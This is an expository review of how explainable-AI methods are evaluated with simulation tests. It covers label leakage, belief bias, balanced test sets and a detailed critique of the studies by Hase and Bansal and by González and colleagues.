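# Whether people learn a model's logic from explanations or answer from what they already know

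## Two ways to predict what a model will do

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of computer science that tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. Its researchers have proposed hundreds of ways to explain a model's outputs, such as highlighting the words in a text that contributed most. To test whether such explanations work, many researchers show participants some inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, then ask them to predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Researchers commonly take correct predictions as a sign that participants understand the model. But people usually know something about the task already, and a model that does the task well will mostly give the answers they would have given anyway. They can therefore score well without having learned anything about the model.

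In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) gave a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The classifier's output was "positive". They also ran Anchor, an explanation method that searches for a short rule under which the model nearly always gives the same output. For this review, Anchor returned one word, "bittersweet". A participant asked to guess the classifier's output might see "bittersweet" highlighted in green, the colour for positive, and correctly answer "positive".

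She could have reached this answer in three ways. She may have learned from earlier examples that the classifier tends to predict "positive" when "bittersweet" occurs, and applied that rule. She may have ignored the classifier and judged the review for herself as favourable. Or she may have looked only at the colour, which means "positive" in this display whatever word it marks. All three earn the same score, but only the first shows any knowledge of how the classifier works.

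Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, drew the same distinction as a causal diagram. A correct prediction can come from the input alone, from the content of the explanation, or from the explanation giving away the output, which they call label leakage. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with "exhaustion" among the choices. The explanation was that someone who runs too hard is likely to be exhausted. A reader can pick the answer from that sentence without seeing the question. Such leakage is the normal case: using a language model as the reader, Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a set of sentence pairs. They don't regard a leaking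 explanation as a bad one, since it may also contain useful content. Their remedy is to measure how much the explanation adds to a prediction from the input alone, to do this separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and to average the two gains with equal weight:

score = ½ (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items)

### What the tests ask for

In this literature, an explanation is information about a model's decision or behaviour, such as highlighted words, a changed example or a written reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who set out the prediction tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, conceded that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". A feature attribution is a specific kind of explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used attribution method, runs the model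 on sampled variations of one input and fits a simple linear model to the results, which gives each selected word a positive or negative weight. Because the linear model only approximates the real one, the weights can be wrong about what drives the output, and a participant who studies them closely may learn a rule that the model does not follow.

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version shows the explanation along with that input. Hase and Bansal pointed out that this makes the test trivial for many methods because the explanation can reveal the output. The standard LIME display, for example, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore showed explanations only with a set of learning examples, then tested people on new inputs without explanations.

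The meaning of "counterfactual simulation" has changed since 2017, when Doshi-Velez and Kim described giving people an input, its output and an explanation, and asking what they would have to change to get a different output. Because collecting people's own edits is slow, Hase and Bansal had the researcher edit the input and the participant predict the new output. Most later work follows them, though the size of the edit varies widely. Hase and Bansal replaced a few words, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) keeps a passage of text and replaces the whole question about it, so the explanation of the first answer may have little bearing on the second.

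Both tests ask for the model's output "regardless of the true output", as Doshi-Velez and Kim put it for forward simulation. Another review from Hase and Bansal's study reads, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." Most readers would call this negative, but the classifier's output was "positive". LIME's positive weights for "funny" and "moment", added to the starting value, came to 1.04, while "sucks" got only −0.23. A participant who answers "negative" may have judged the film correctly but has still failed to predict the classifier's output.

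Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, express the distinction with two functions. The function *f* maps each input to its true answer, and *g* maps each input to the model's output, so the model errs wherever they differ. A person has her own approximation of each. Both draw on task knowledge, which is what she already believes about the right answer and what it depends on. In sentiment analysis, that includes knowing what words mean and whether they are positive or negative. Chen and colleagues note that these intuitions may be wrong. A simulation test is supposed to measure her approximation of *g*, but she can answer from her approximation of *f* instead. If the model is accurate, the two will usually give the same answer.

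The model rule in this sense is only the mapping from inputs to outputs, not the computation that produces them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, illustrate the difference with Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same sorted list. Even a perfect simulation score would not show that a person reaches the model's outputs by a procedure like the model's.

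### How far ignoring the model can take you

Suppose a task has two possible answers. The model is right on 90% of items, and a person who pays no attention to the model is right on 95%. If their errors are independent, her answer matches the model's output whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

So she reaches a simulation accuracy of 86% without knowing anything about the model. With more than two possible answers, the figure would be slightly lower, because she and the model could both be wrong but give different answers. Geirhos and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how often people and image-recognition networks will be right or wrong together by chance. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was right on about 81% of its test reviews, so she, being right 95% of the time, would match it on about 78% of them.

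Counted over 1,000 items, the example looks like this:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855, same answer | 45, different answers |
| Model wrong | 95, different answers | 5, same answer |

Someone who knew the model's rule perfectly would score 1,000, and would outscore someone who didn't know it at all only on the 140 items where the two answers differ. A 32-question test would contain four or five such items.

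The obvious fix is to choose the items so that the model is right on half and wrong on half. The sum then becomes 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. The person's own skill does not affect the result, because if she is right on a share *q* of the items, she matches the model on 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*), which is a half for any *q*. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as the expected score for always giving the true answer on a balanced set. However, people who tend to make the same errors as the model will beat it without having learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal were the first to combine balancing with a no-explanation baseline, the score people reach when they see the same examples and outputs without explanations.

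Balancing also makes the test more sensitive. If explanations taught our reader the model's output on half of the items where she would have disagreed with it, and changed nothing else, her score would rise from 86% to 93% on the ordinary set and from 50% to 75% on the balanced set. A small study could easily miss the gain on the ordinary set.

### Disagreement items

A disagreement item is one on which the model's output differs from the answer a person would give unaided. These items provide the evidence about whether people have learned the model's logic, because when the two answers agree, a person can predict correctly without knowing anything about the model. On a disagreement item, a person who relies on her own view is certain to be wrong, so a correct prediction must come from the model's rule, a leak of the output, or a lucky guess.

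If a test had only disagreement items and two possible answers for each, a participant who noticed the pattern could score 100% by always giving the opposite of her own view. Adding an equal number of agreement items would lower that strategy's score to 50%.

The model can be right on a disagreement item, because the person may be the one who is wrong. In the table above, the model is wrong on 95 of the 140, so treating disagreement items as the model's errors would be roughly right. Where people are poor at the task, the model can be right on most of them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used genuine and fake hotel reviews, which people tell apart only about 60% of the time. Its two models were right on 88% and 90%. If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 60%, with independent errors, they will differ on 42 of 100 reviews, and the model will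 be right on 36 of those. A researcher who selected the model's ten errors would miss those 36 reviews and include four on which the person makes the same mistake.

Under the same assumptions, someone who ignores the model would have a simulation accuracy of 58%. In Arora and colleagues' study, participants who saw no explanations scored 57.1% with one model and 53.1% with the other. We would expect scores like these if participants mostly judged the reviews for themselves, but random guessing would not have scored much lower.

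Even where a task looks easy, the true answer is a poor stand-in for what people believe. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) asked people to read a passage and a question, then mark the words they thought a model would pick as its answer. In the groups that saw no explanations, the marked words matched the true answer in only 34% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and the passages. These figures are an imperfect measure of participants' own opinions, because participants were trying to guess the model's answer, but they do suggest that a researcher should collect each person's unaided answer before showing her anything about the model. A separate group can supply typical answers, but not which items a given participant would have got right on her own.

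### Four abilities that can come apart

If someone does well on disagreement items and no explanation gave the output away, it is still unclear what they have learned, because at least four abilities could count as learning the model's logic.

A person may be able to predict a model's output on new cases, which is what forward simulation measures. This takes some general knowledge of the model, or at least a good memory for similar examples. She may also be able to predict what happens when a case is altered. For example, if a classifier labeled a review that mentions a funny moment or two "positive", would the label change if "sucks" became "bothers"? Here she already knows the original output and only has to judge whether the edit matters, so an explanation of that one decision can be enough. Hase and Bansal tested this item, and the output stayed positive. Correct responses rose from three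 out of six to five out of six after people saw explanations, which is far too small a sample to prove anything but illustrates how explanations are meant to help.

Stating a model's rule is a further ability, beyond predicting its output. Some studies test part of this ability, and Chen and colleagues describe work in which participants pick the most and least influential features from a list, or say which way a feature pushes the output. A person who has learned the rule may also be able to apply it in new conditions, such as on reviews of a different kind of product or without the highlights she relied on.

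Being able to state a model's rule doesn't guarantee being able to predict its output, or the reverse. A participant can report that the classifier treats "funny" as positive but not know whether one "funny" outweighs one "sucks", so she can state part of the rule but can't use it to predict the result when both words appear. Someone else might predict well from a feel for similar examples but be unable to explain her predictions. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, 2023) uses "comprehension" for knowing that something is so and "enabledness" for knowing how to do or decide something, and treats each as ranging from shallow to deep.

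Hase and Bansal also found experimental evidence that the two kinds of prediction are distinct. One of their methods explained an output by showing a similar known review, which helped people predict the model's output for altered cases but not for new ones. They suggest that such explanations may help only when people see them next to the input.

Arora and colleagues found a different split, between predicting a model's output and editing the input to make the model less confident in that output. The editing task, which used hotel reviews, is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim first meant by a counterfactual test. The simpler of the two models was linear, giving each word a fixed weight, and some participants saw those weights as highlights during training. On later reviews without highlights, they were not clearly better than the control group at predicting the output (54.5% against 53.1%),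 but their edits cut the model's confidence by 8.9 points on average, against 5.9 for the control group. Arora and colleagues interpret this to mean that people can learn a few associations between words and outputs and use them without knowing how all the words combine.

Participants kept little of this advantage once the highlights were gone. While the highlights were on screen, people who had them managed to reverse the model's output on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for the control group. Without the highlights, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%.

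## A simulation test balanced for model errors

Hase and Bansal used four controls. They explained one set of items and tested people on another, measured how well people predicted the model's outputs before seeing any explanation, included equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect outputs, and required people to answer every item. Earlier studies had used some of these controls, but Hase and Bansal describe theirs as the first to combine all four. Three studies from 2018 show why each control matters.

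### What the controls correct

The easiest way to spoil a test is to show people the explanation for the same item they have to predict. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked online workers to guess how a neural network had classified a film review, and highlighted ten or twenty words in the review. The highlights marked evidence for the network's own output, so a worker who saw "brilliant" and "terrific" highlighted could answer "positive" without reading the rest. Nguyen even used reviews like that as attention checks, because no attentive worker should get them wrong.

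The choice of highlighted words made a large difference. When the network had wrongly classed positive reviews as negative, workers who saw ten random words highlighted predicted its output 36% of the time, while those who saw the ten words whose removal most reduced its confidence were right 78% of the time. This gain isn't strong evidence that workers learned about the network, even though many of these reviews were probably disagreement items, because workers only had to notice whether the highlighted words were mostly positive or negative. Hase and Bansal's forward test prevents this by leaving explanations off the test items, although some of their students found it hard to remember in the prediction rounds what they had learned from the examples.

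A score also means little without a baseline from people who saw no explanations. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) compared workers who practised with explanations and workers who practised without them. The model answered questions about photographs, and workers had to pick its exact answer from 1,000 possibilities. Without feedback, they were right 21% of the time. Workers who first practised on 50 images, and saw the model's answer after each guess, were right 51% of the time on 50 new ones. Explanations, such as a map of the image regions the model attended to, made no significant difference to either score. Given this study, Hase and Bansal's later claim that no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained is too strong.

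*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), which introduced the Anchor method, shows most clearly why test cases should be balanced. In its study, 26 students looked through ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output on ten random test cases. They made predictions again after seeing one explanation and after seeing two. Before seeing any explanation, the students were already right on 83% of the cases they answered from a dataset about whether people released from prison were arrested again. Because the cases were random, we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from the ten examples and how much from the students' own ideas about who reoffends. Nguyen had partly balanced the test cases by sampling up to 50 documents for each combination of true label and output. The network made too few mistakes to fill the quotas, so workers saw 100 film reviews that it had classified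 correctly and 62 that it had got wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues also let students answer "I don't know", and calculated accuracy only on the remaining cases. This favours explanations that apply to few cases. On a dataset about people's incomes, students who had seen one Anchor rule answered 43% of the cases and got all of them right, while students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and got 68% of those right. If students had guessed at random on the cases they skipped, their overall scores would have been much closer, at about 72% with Anchor and 66% with LIME. On the re-arrest data, the two methods had almost the same accuracy on answered cases, about 98%, but the same calculation gives 62% for Anchor, 77% for LIME and 71% for no explanation.

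### Two rounds of prediction

In the forward test, a student first studied 16 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs. She then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time she had, and could not look back at the examples. Next she studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Hase and Bansal took the difference between her two scores as the effect of the explanations.

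The inputs contained equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50%. Students knew about this balancing and had to show in a screening test that they understood it.

The counterfactual test had no separate learning phase. A student saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, she saw all this again with an explanation of the original output. A program made the edits by replacing a few words in a review with similar ones, or by changing one to three entries in an income record. Half of the edits changed the model's output and half did not, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

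Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. They excluded two who did badly on the screening test and one who finished implausibly fast, leaving 29. Ten of these came back for a second test with a different dataset and explanation method, for a total of 39 tests and 2,166 responses. The tests were spread over ten conditions, one for each combination of two datasets and five methods, so a typical condition had only three or four tests.

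One dataset contained 10,662 film-review excerpts. The other contained records of 15,682 people, and the model had to classify each person as earning more than $50,000 a year or not. The neural network for the income data classified about 83% of its test records correctly, a slightly higher share than the film-review network.

### Five explanations of one review

The "bittersweet" review, which the network classed as positive, illustrates how much the five methods differ. Hase and Bansal's edited version read "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the network classed it as negative. A student had to predict this change with the help of one of the following:

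- **Anchor** gave the single word "bittersweet" as enough for a positive output. The edited review no longer contains that word, so the rule has no bearing on it.
- **LIME** gave five words with weights, all smaller than 0.04, and a starting value of 0.91. Three of the five words had changed, but with weights so small a student would expect the output to stay positive.
- **Decision Boundary** searches for a small edit that reverses the output, and lists the steps. It arrived at "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which is hard to compare with the edit in the test.
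- **Prototype** is a separate classifier that gives each input the class of the most similar stored example. It shows that example and the words that mattered for the match. Here it showed a review praising a first-time director, and marked no words.
- **Composite** combines versions of the other four.

After seeing explanations, students answered correctly in 7 of 13 cases, and no method improved on its first-round score. For LIME, the explanation was at fault, because a student who reasoned carefully from the weights would have got the answer wrong. A low score on such an item can therefore mean that the student followed the explanation correctly.

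### Two clear gains out of twenty

Hase and Bansal analysed the responses twice, once by type of data and once by type of test. The table shows the change from the first round to the second in percentage points, with 95% margins. Each data column combines both tests, and each test column combines both datasets.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-round score | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
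| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income records from 70.74% to 81.99% (p = .014), with an interval for the gain of about 2 to 20 points. Prototype raised accuracy in the counterfactual test from 63.13% to 72.66% (p = .032), with an interval of about 1 to 18 points. The other 18 results are inconclusive, so they don't show that the explanations failed. For instance, Composite explanations of film reviews could have lowered students' accuracy by up to 7 points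 or raised it by up to 15.

Even the two significant results are weaker than they look. When there is no effect, a p-value below .05 comes up by chance one time in twenty, and the table has twenty comparisons. If no explanation had worked and the comparisons were independent, we would expect one such result on average, and about a quarter of studies like this would produce two or more. The real odds are somewhat different because every response counts once under its dataset and once under its test. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives p < .0025. Neither result comes close to that, and neither would meet the .005 threshold we would get by counting only the ten comparisons in its own grouping.

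The groups were also very small. LIME's result on the income records comes from 179 responses, and since one student could give up to 64, as few as three students may have produced it. Hase and Bansal's statistical method allows for differences between students, but three or four people are too few to estimate those differences well.

The students' opinions of the explanations did not predict which ones were useful. Hase and Bansal asked them to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On the income records, Composite explanations averaged 5.10, second only to LIME's 5.36, although they barely changed students' test scores.

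Hase and Bansal then checked whether students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the edited version correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and for income records, between −2.6 and +5.3 points. A modest link is still possible, but the ratings alone would not have been good evidence that the explanations worked.

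### Why students started above 50%

Before seeing any explanations, students correctly predicted 62.67% of the model's outputs on film reviews and 70.74% on income records. They can't have reached these scores just by giving the true label, at least in the forward test.

The students may have learned something about the model's rule from the 16 unexplained examples. Each showed both the true label and the model's output, so an attentive student could see where the model went wrong and look for a pattern.

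A person who makes the same mistakes as the model would raise her score just as well. One review in the study calls a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys". The review's true label is positive, but the network classified it as negative. A reader who takes "cynical" as a criticism would make the same mistake, and the test would credit her with a correct prediction.

This is even more likely with the income records, because nobody can tell from a person's age, job and marital status what that person actually earns. A student would probably guess a high income for someone who is married and works long hours. Ribeiro and colleagues found a rule very much like this in another model trained on income data of the same kind: for married people in the United States who worked more than 45 hours a week, its output was nearly always "over $50,000". If the network in Hase and Bansal's study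 relied on similar patterns, it and the student would both be wrong about the same exceptions. Suppose she agrees with 90% of the model's correct outputs and with half of its mistakes. On a balanced set she scores

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

which is about what students scored in the first round of the forward test.

Balancing does even less to keep task knowledge out of the counterfactual test. The edited inputs have no true label, and a student can often tell from the meaning of the words whether an edit matters. For example, replacing "rich with human events" with "vibrant with devoid events" makes a review sound worse, and the model's output did change.

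A high starting score makes the gains harder to interpret, though it doesn't invalidate them, since anything that helped students equally in both rounds cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. Students may have learned something surprising about the income network from LIME's weights, or they may have seen that the network used the obvious cues and trusted their own guesses more. Separate scores for the model's correct and incorrect outputs would help distinguish these possibilities, but Hase and Bansal's main results combine them.

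### What a second attempt does by itself

Students could have improved in the second round of the forward test because of repetition as well as the explanations. By then, they had studied the examples twice and had already attempted every test item once. After one round of predictions, a student knows what she is unsure about and can look for it when she returns to the examples. But Hase and Bansal wrote that any improvement must come from the explanations, because nothing else had changed. Measuring the effect of repetition would have required a group that went through the same examples again without explanations, and students in all ten conditions received explanations before or during their second round.

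Chandrasekaran and colleagues let each worker take part only once, because familiarity with the model would carry over from one task to the next. Their results suggest that such effects can be large. Practice with feedback, without explanations, improved workers' ability to predict the model's exact answer by 30 points. That gain came from a first set of examples, and we would expect a second look at the same 16 to add much less.

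Hase and Bansal did check another possible explanation, regression to the mean. Groups that do unusually badly in a first round tend to improve in the second whatever happens in between. But the largest gains came from groups that started above the average or no more than 1.15 points below it, so regression to the mean can't account for much of the improvement.

The paper's figures also give some evidence about the effect of practice. In the forward test, the five methods changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average, and three of the five changes were negative. Practice therefore helped little in that test, unless the explanations confused students enough to cancel out its benefit. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by 6 points on average. Every kind of explanation may help a little when people see it next to the original input, or the explanations may have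 done nothing and students simply did better on their second try. Prototype's significant gain comes from this test.

Comparing the methods with each other largely avoids the problem, since practice should help all groups about equally. LIME's gain on the income records was about 8 points larger than the average gain of the other four methods. If we treat the groups as independent, the published intervals imply a margin of roughly 10 points either way. Prototype led the counterfactual test by about 4 points, with a similar margin. Prototype is also a separate classifier, so its students were predicting a different model from the other groups.

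The Composite group also saw LIME's weights, alongside the other explanations, but improved by only 0.33 points on the income records. If the weights taught students how the income network works, this group should have benefited too, unless the additional material interfered.

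## Testing with models that disagree with people

In Hase and Bansal's balanced test, a student could still score well by making the same mistakes as the model. González and colleagues made this much harder by training a model to give answers that hardly any reader would choose. Anyone who predicts such answers correctly can't be relying on task knowledge.

### Belief bias

González and colleagues call the problem belief bias, a term from the psychology of reasoning for the tendency to judge a statement by what one already believes instead of by its logic. They illustrate it with a pair of arguments:

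- All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals, and no animals can fly, so no cats can fly.

Both arguments are valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises whether or not the premises are true. Yet people reject the argument about birds more often. Both arguments include the implausible premise that no animals can fly, and only their conclusions differ in plausibility. González and colleagues attribute the difference to a less believable premise, which does not fit this example. González's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Towards Human-centered Natural Language Processing*, gives a definition that fits better, in which the plausibility of the conclusion biases people's judgement of the argument.

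A participant in a simulation test shows the same bias if she has good evidence that the model will give an absurd answer but predicts the sensible one anyway. However, unlike someone judging a syllogism, who has all the information she needs, a participant who hasn't worked out the model's rule has nothing better to go on than her own answer, so predicting the true answer may be a reasonable guess. Simulation scores don't distinguish such a guess from bias, and González and colleagues call both "belief bias".

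González and colleagues had several reasons to expect belief bias among paid crowd workers. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking, and attribute belief bias to the fast kind. Time pressure makes people rely more on their beliefs, and crowd workers can raise their hourly pay by rushing. People also tend to think more analytically about threatening or offensive material than about neutral text, such as the Wikipedia passages common in language research. González and colleagues doubted that a learning phase like Hase and Bansal's would solve the problem, since people prefer shortcuts even after training, and answering from their own beliefs usually works when the model is accurate.

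### A model that answers with the last word

The task was reading comprehension, in which a model receives a passage and a question and marks part of the passage as the answer. González and colleagues took their questions from SQuAD 2.0, a large collection based on Wikipedia articles. They trained one copy of BERT, a language model, to answer the questions in the ordinary way. They trained another copy to mark the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears. A few lines of code could apply the same rule, but the explanation methods they wanted to test only work on neural networks.

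The last-word model learned its rule well, with an F1 score of about 0.90. F1 measures how much the words of two answers overlap, and 1 is a perfect match. Against the true answers, its F1 was only 0.17, compared with 0.79 for the good model.

One question was "when was the latin version of the word norman first recorded?" According to the passage, Latin forms of the name were recorded in the 9th century. A good model should therefore answer "9th century", but the last-word model, following its rule, outputs "recorded". Nobody would give that answer to a "when" question, so the model clearly disagrees with people on this item.

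González and colleagues also tested each model on passages with an added distractor sentence, a technique that Robin Jia and Percy Liang had introduced in 2017 to mislead models without misleading people. For the Norman question, a distractor might give the century in which someone first wrote down the Latin word for the Saxons. A reader would notice that this is a different word, but the good model might answer with that century. A participant who predicted the correct answer, "9th century", would then be wrong about the model. The last-word model would still answer "recorded", provided the new sentence came at the end. Consistent with this, distractors lowered the good model's F1 from 0.79 to 0.66 but the last-word model's only from 0.17 to 0.15. Distractors are therefore mainly useful for creating disagreement items for the good model.

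### What the highlights changed

González and colleagues recruited 123 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them $5.25 for about 20 minutes. Each person answered 35 questions, which produced about 4,300 responses to 120 different questions. Each person took part in only one of twelve conditions, one for each combination of model, passage type and explanation. If the conditions were equal in size, each had about ten people.

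Participants were told to guess the model's answer, not to give the right one. They marked the shortest passage they thought matched it, then saw the model's actual answer before moving on. Some participants saw no explanations. The others saw highlights from one of two feature attribution methods. Plain gradients measure how strongly the model's output would respond to a small change in each word. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and their inventors intended them to catch influences that plain gradients can miss. The display highlighted the ten words that scored highest for the start of the model's answer and the ten that scored highest for its end, and these were often the same words. The highlights stayed on screen while participants made their predictions.

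In the explanation groups, accuracy rose after around 15 questions. González and colleagues therefore treated everyone's first 15 answers as training and scored the remaining 20. In each cell of this table, the first number is the share of answers that matched the model's, and the second is the share that matched the true answer:

| | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
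| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.06 |
| Last-word model, distractors | 0.12 / 0.34 | 0.63 / 0.18 | 0.72 / 0.15 |
| Good model, ordinary passages | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.81 |
| Good model, distractors | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.49 / 0.60 |

Highlights significantly improved people's predictions of the model's answer in every case except one, plain gradients for the good model with distractors.

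The results for the good model on ordinary passages show why a simulation score alone is hard to interpret. With integrated gradients, the rate at which people's predictions matched the model's answer rose by 39 points, but the rate at which they matched the true answer rose by 42. The highlights may simply have helped people find the right answer in the passage, and the good model usually gave that answer too.

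On ordinary passages, plain gradients raised matches with the last-word model by 53 points but lowered matches with the true answer from 48% to 6%. Knowing more about the Normans would not help anyone predict "recorded". These results are much stronger evidence against task knowledge as the source of the gain than any result in Hase and Bansal's study.

The group without explanations matched the last-word model only 16% of the time on ordinary passages, even though the answer they saw after every question was usually just the question's last word. González and colleagues interpret this as belief bias, because participants chose the true answer more often. But at least 36% of the answers matched neither the model nor the truth, so many people must have been guessing or trying out other ideas. González and colleagues also suggest that some participants mixed their own answers with random ones,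 or weren't motivated to look for a pattern. The reported payment didn't depend on accuracy, and the researchers recommend that future studies reward accurate, analytical work.

### Which method comes out ahead

On ordinary passages, integrated gradients did better than plain gradients with the good model (84% against 79%), but worse with the last-word model (58% against 69%). González and colleagues conclude that researchers who test only a good model could recommend the wrong method.

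The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it first appears. The paper reports that the 11-point gap for the last-word model is statistically significant, but makes no such claim about the 5-point gap in the other direction. Each condition had roughly 200 scored answers, so the margin of error on the 5-point gap would be 7 or 8 points even if every answer were independent. The true margin is probably larger, because each person gave 20 answers.

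The reversal also depends on leaving out the first 15 answers. González and colleagues give the results for all answers in an appendix, and there plain gradients lead in all four comparisons:

| Matches with the model, all answers | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last-word model, ordinary passages | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Last-word model, distractors | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Good model, ordinary passages | 0.71 | 0.82 |
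| Good model, distractors | 0.46 | 0.57 |

González and colleagues say that participants took longer to get used to integrated gradients, perhaps because the method highlighted words that seemed irrelevant. This explanation is reasonable, and excluding early answers makes sense if the aim is to measure how people perform after practice. But the researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off after seeing when accuracy rose, and which method does better with the good model depends on that cut-off. A replication should fix it in advance. With or without the early answers, the scores support the narrower conclusion that the difference between the two methods depends on the model. In the full results, plain gradients lead by 30 points with the last-word model on ordinary passages and by 11 points with the good model.

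### Choosing the better model

In a second experiment, 48 participants saw highlights from two models side by side and had to choose the model likely to perform better in general. Each made 30 choices, 1,440 in total. Some compared the good model with the last-word model, and others compared it with a medium model, a smaller version of BERT that scored about 20 F1 points lower.

| Correct choices | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
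|---|---|---|
| Good model against last-word model | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Good model against medium model | 0.52 | 0.85 |

People found the first comparison easy with both methods, and the difference between the methods was not significant. In the second comparison, people who saw plain gradients still chose correctly 85% of the time, while those who saw integrated gradients did hardly better than chance. That difference was highly significant (p < 0.001), and it held whether or not early answers were left out.

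Participants also described how the worse model would fail. One wrote, "Model B is wrong and model A is correct." Another pointed out that the answer had to be a year, but the model had highlighted no years. These comments suggest that they judged the models against their own idea of the right answer. That is a sensible way to choose between models, but it means success in this experiment is not evidence that people learned either model's rule. Judging the models this way also explains why the last-word model was so easy to reject.

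With the medium model, about half of the comments on integrated gradients complained about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. González and colleagues warn that integrated gradients may still have been closer to what the models were doing. If a model relies on words that look irrelevant, a correct explanation will highlight them, and people may mistake a good model for a bad one. Engineers might make better use of such highlights than crowd workers.

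### Showing explanations during the test

González and colleagues object that Hase and Bansal leave explanations out of the forward test, because leaving them out makes the model's behaviour too hard to learn. They argue that no study can show people enough examples unless the task is very easy, and that people who can't learn the rule will fall back on their beliefs. They also object to training people under one set of conditions and testing them under another.

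The first objection has some support. Arora and colleagues reduced the demand on participants' memory by giving them one test review after every two training reviews, instead of saving all the test reviews for the end. Participants still showed no clear gain in predicting the model's output without highlights. Arora and colleagues argue that a model is difficult to predict after only a few examples. But their models combined evidence from many words. The model that González and colleagues built used the last-word rule, which fits in one sentence, so a test without highlights would have been feasible.

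Whether the change in conditions matters depends on the purpose of the test. Testing a reader with highlights makes sense if she will always have them when using the model. But to find out whether she has learned how the model decides, researchers have to remove the highlights at some point, because otherwise she could copy from them.

This is a serious risk in reading comprehension, where the model's answer is part of the text. González and colleagues acknowledge that highlights could mark the answer, but consider it easy to control how much the highlights reveal, and they highlighted only the top ten words. That limit gives little protection when the answer is a single word. If "recorded" is among the ten highlighted words, someone who picks one of them at random will be right 10% of the time. If seven of the ten also appear in the question, which can't contain the answer, the chance rises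 to one in three. Feedback after every question may then teach people which kind of highlighted word to pick.

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) takes the opposite view on leakage. Its researchers trained a separate model for each explanation method to predict another model's outputs, and supplied highlighted words during both training and testing. They accept that written explanations could leak the output, but say that highlights "do not contain additional information". Although every highlighted word is already in the input, the choice of words depends on the model's output and can reveal it, as it did in Nguyen's experiment with film reviews. Leakage can also badly distort a comparison of explanation methods. In experiments for *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, researchers hid the meaning of the class labels from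 language models standing in for human participants, and found that an "explanation" consisting only of the predicted class beat every real method they tested.

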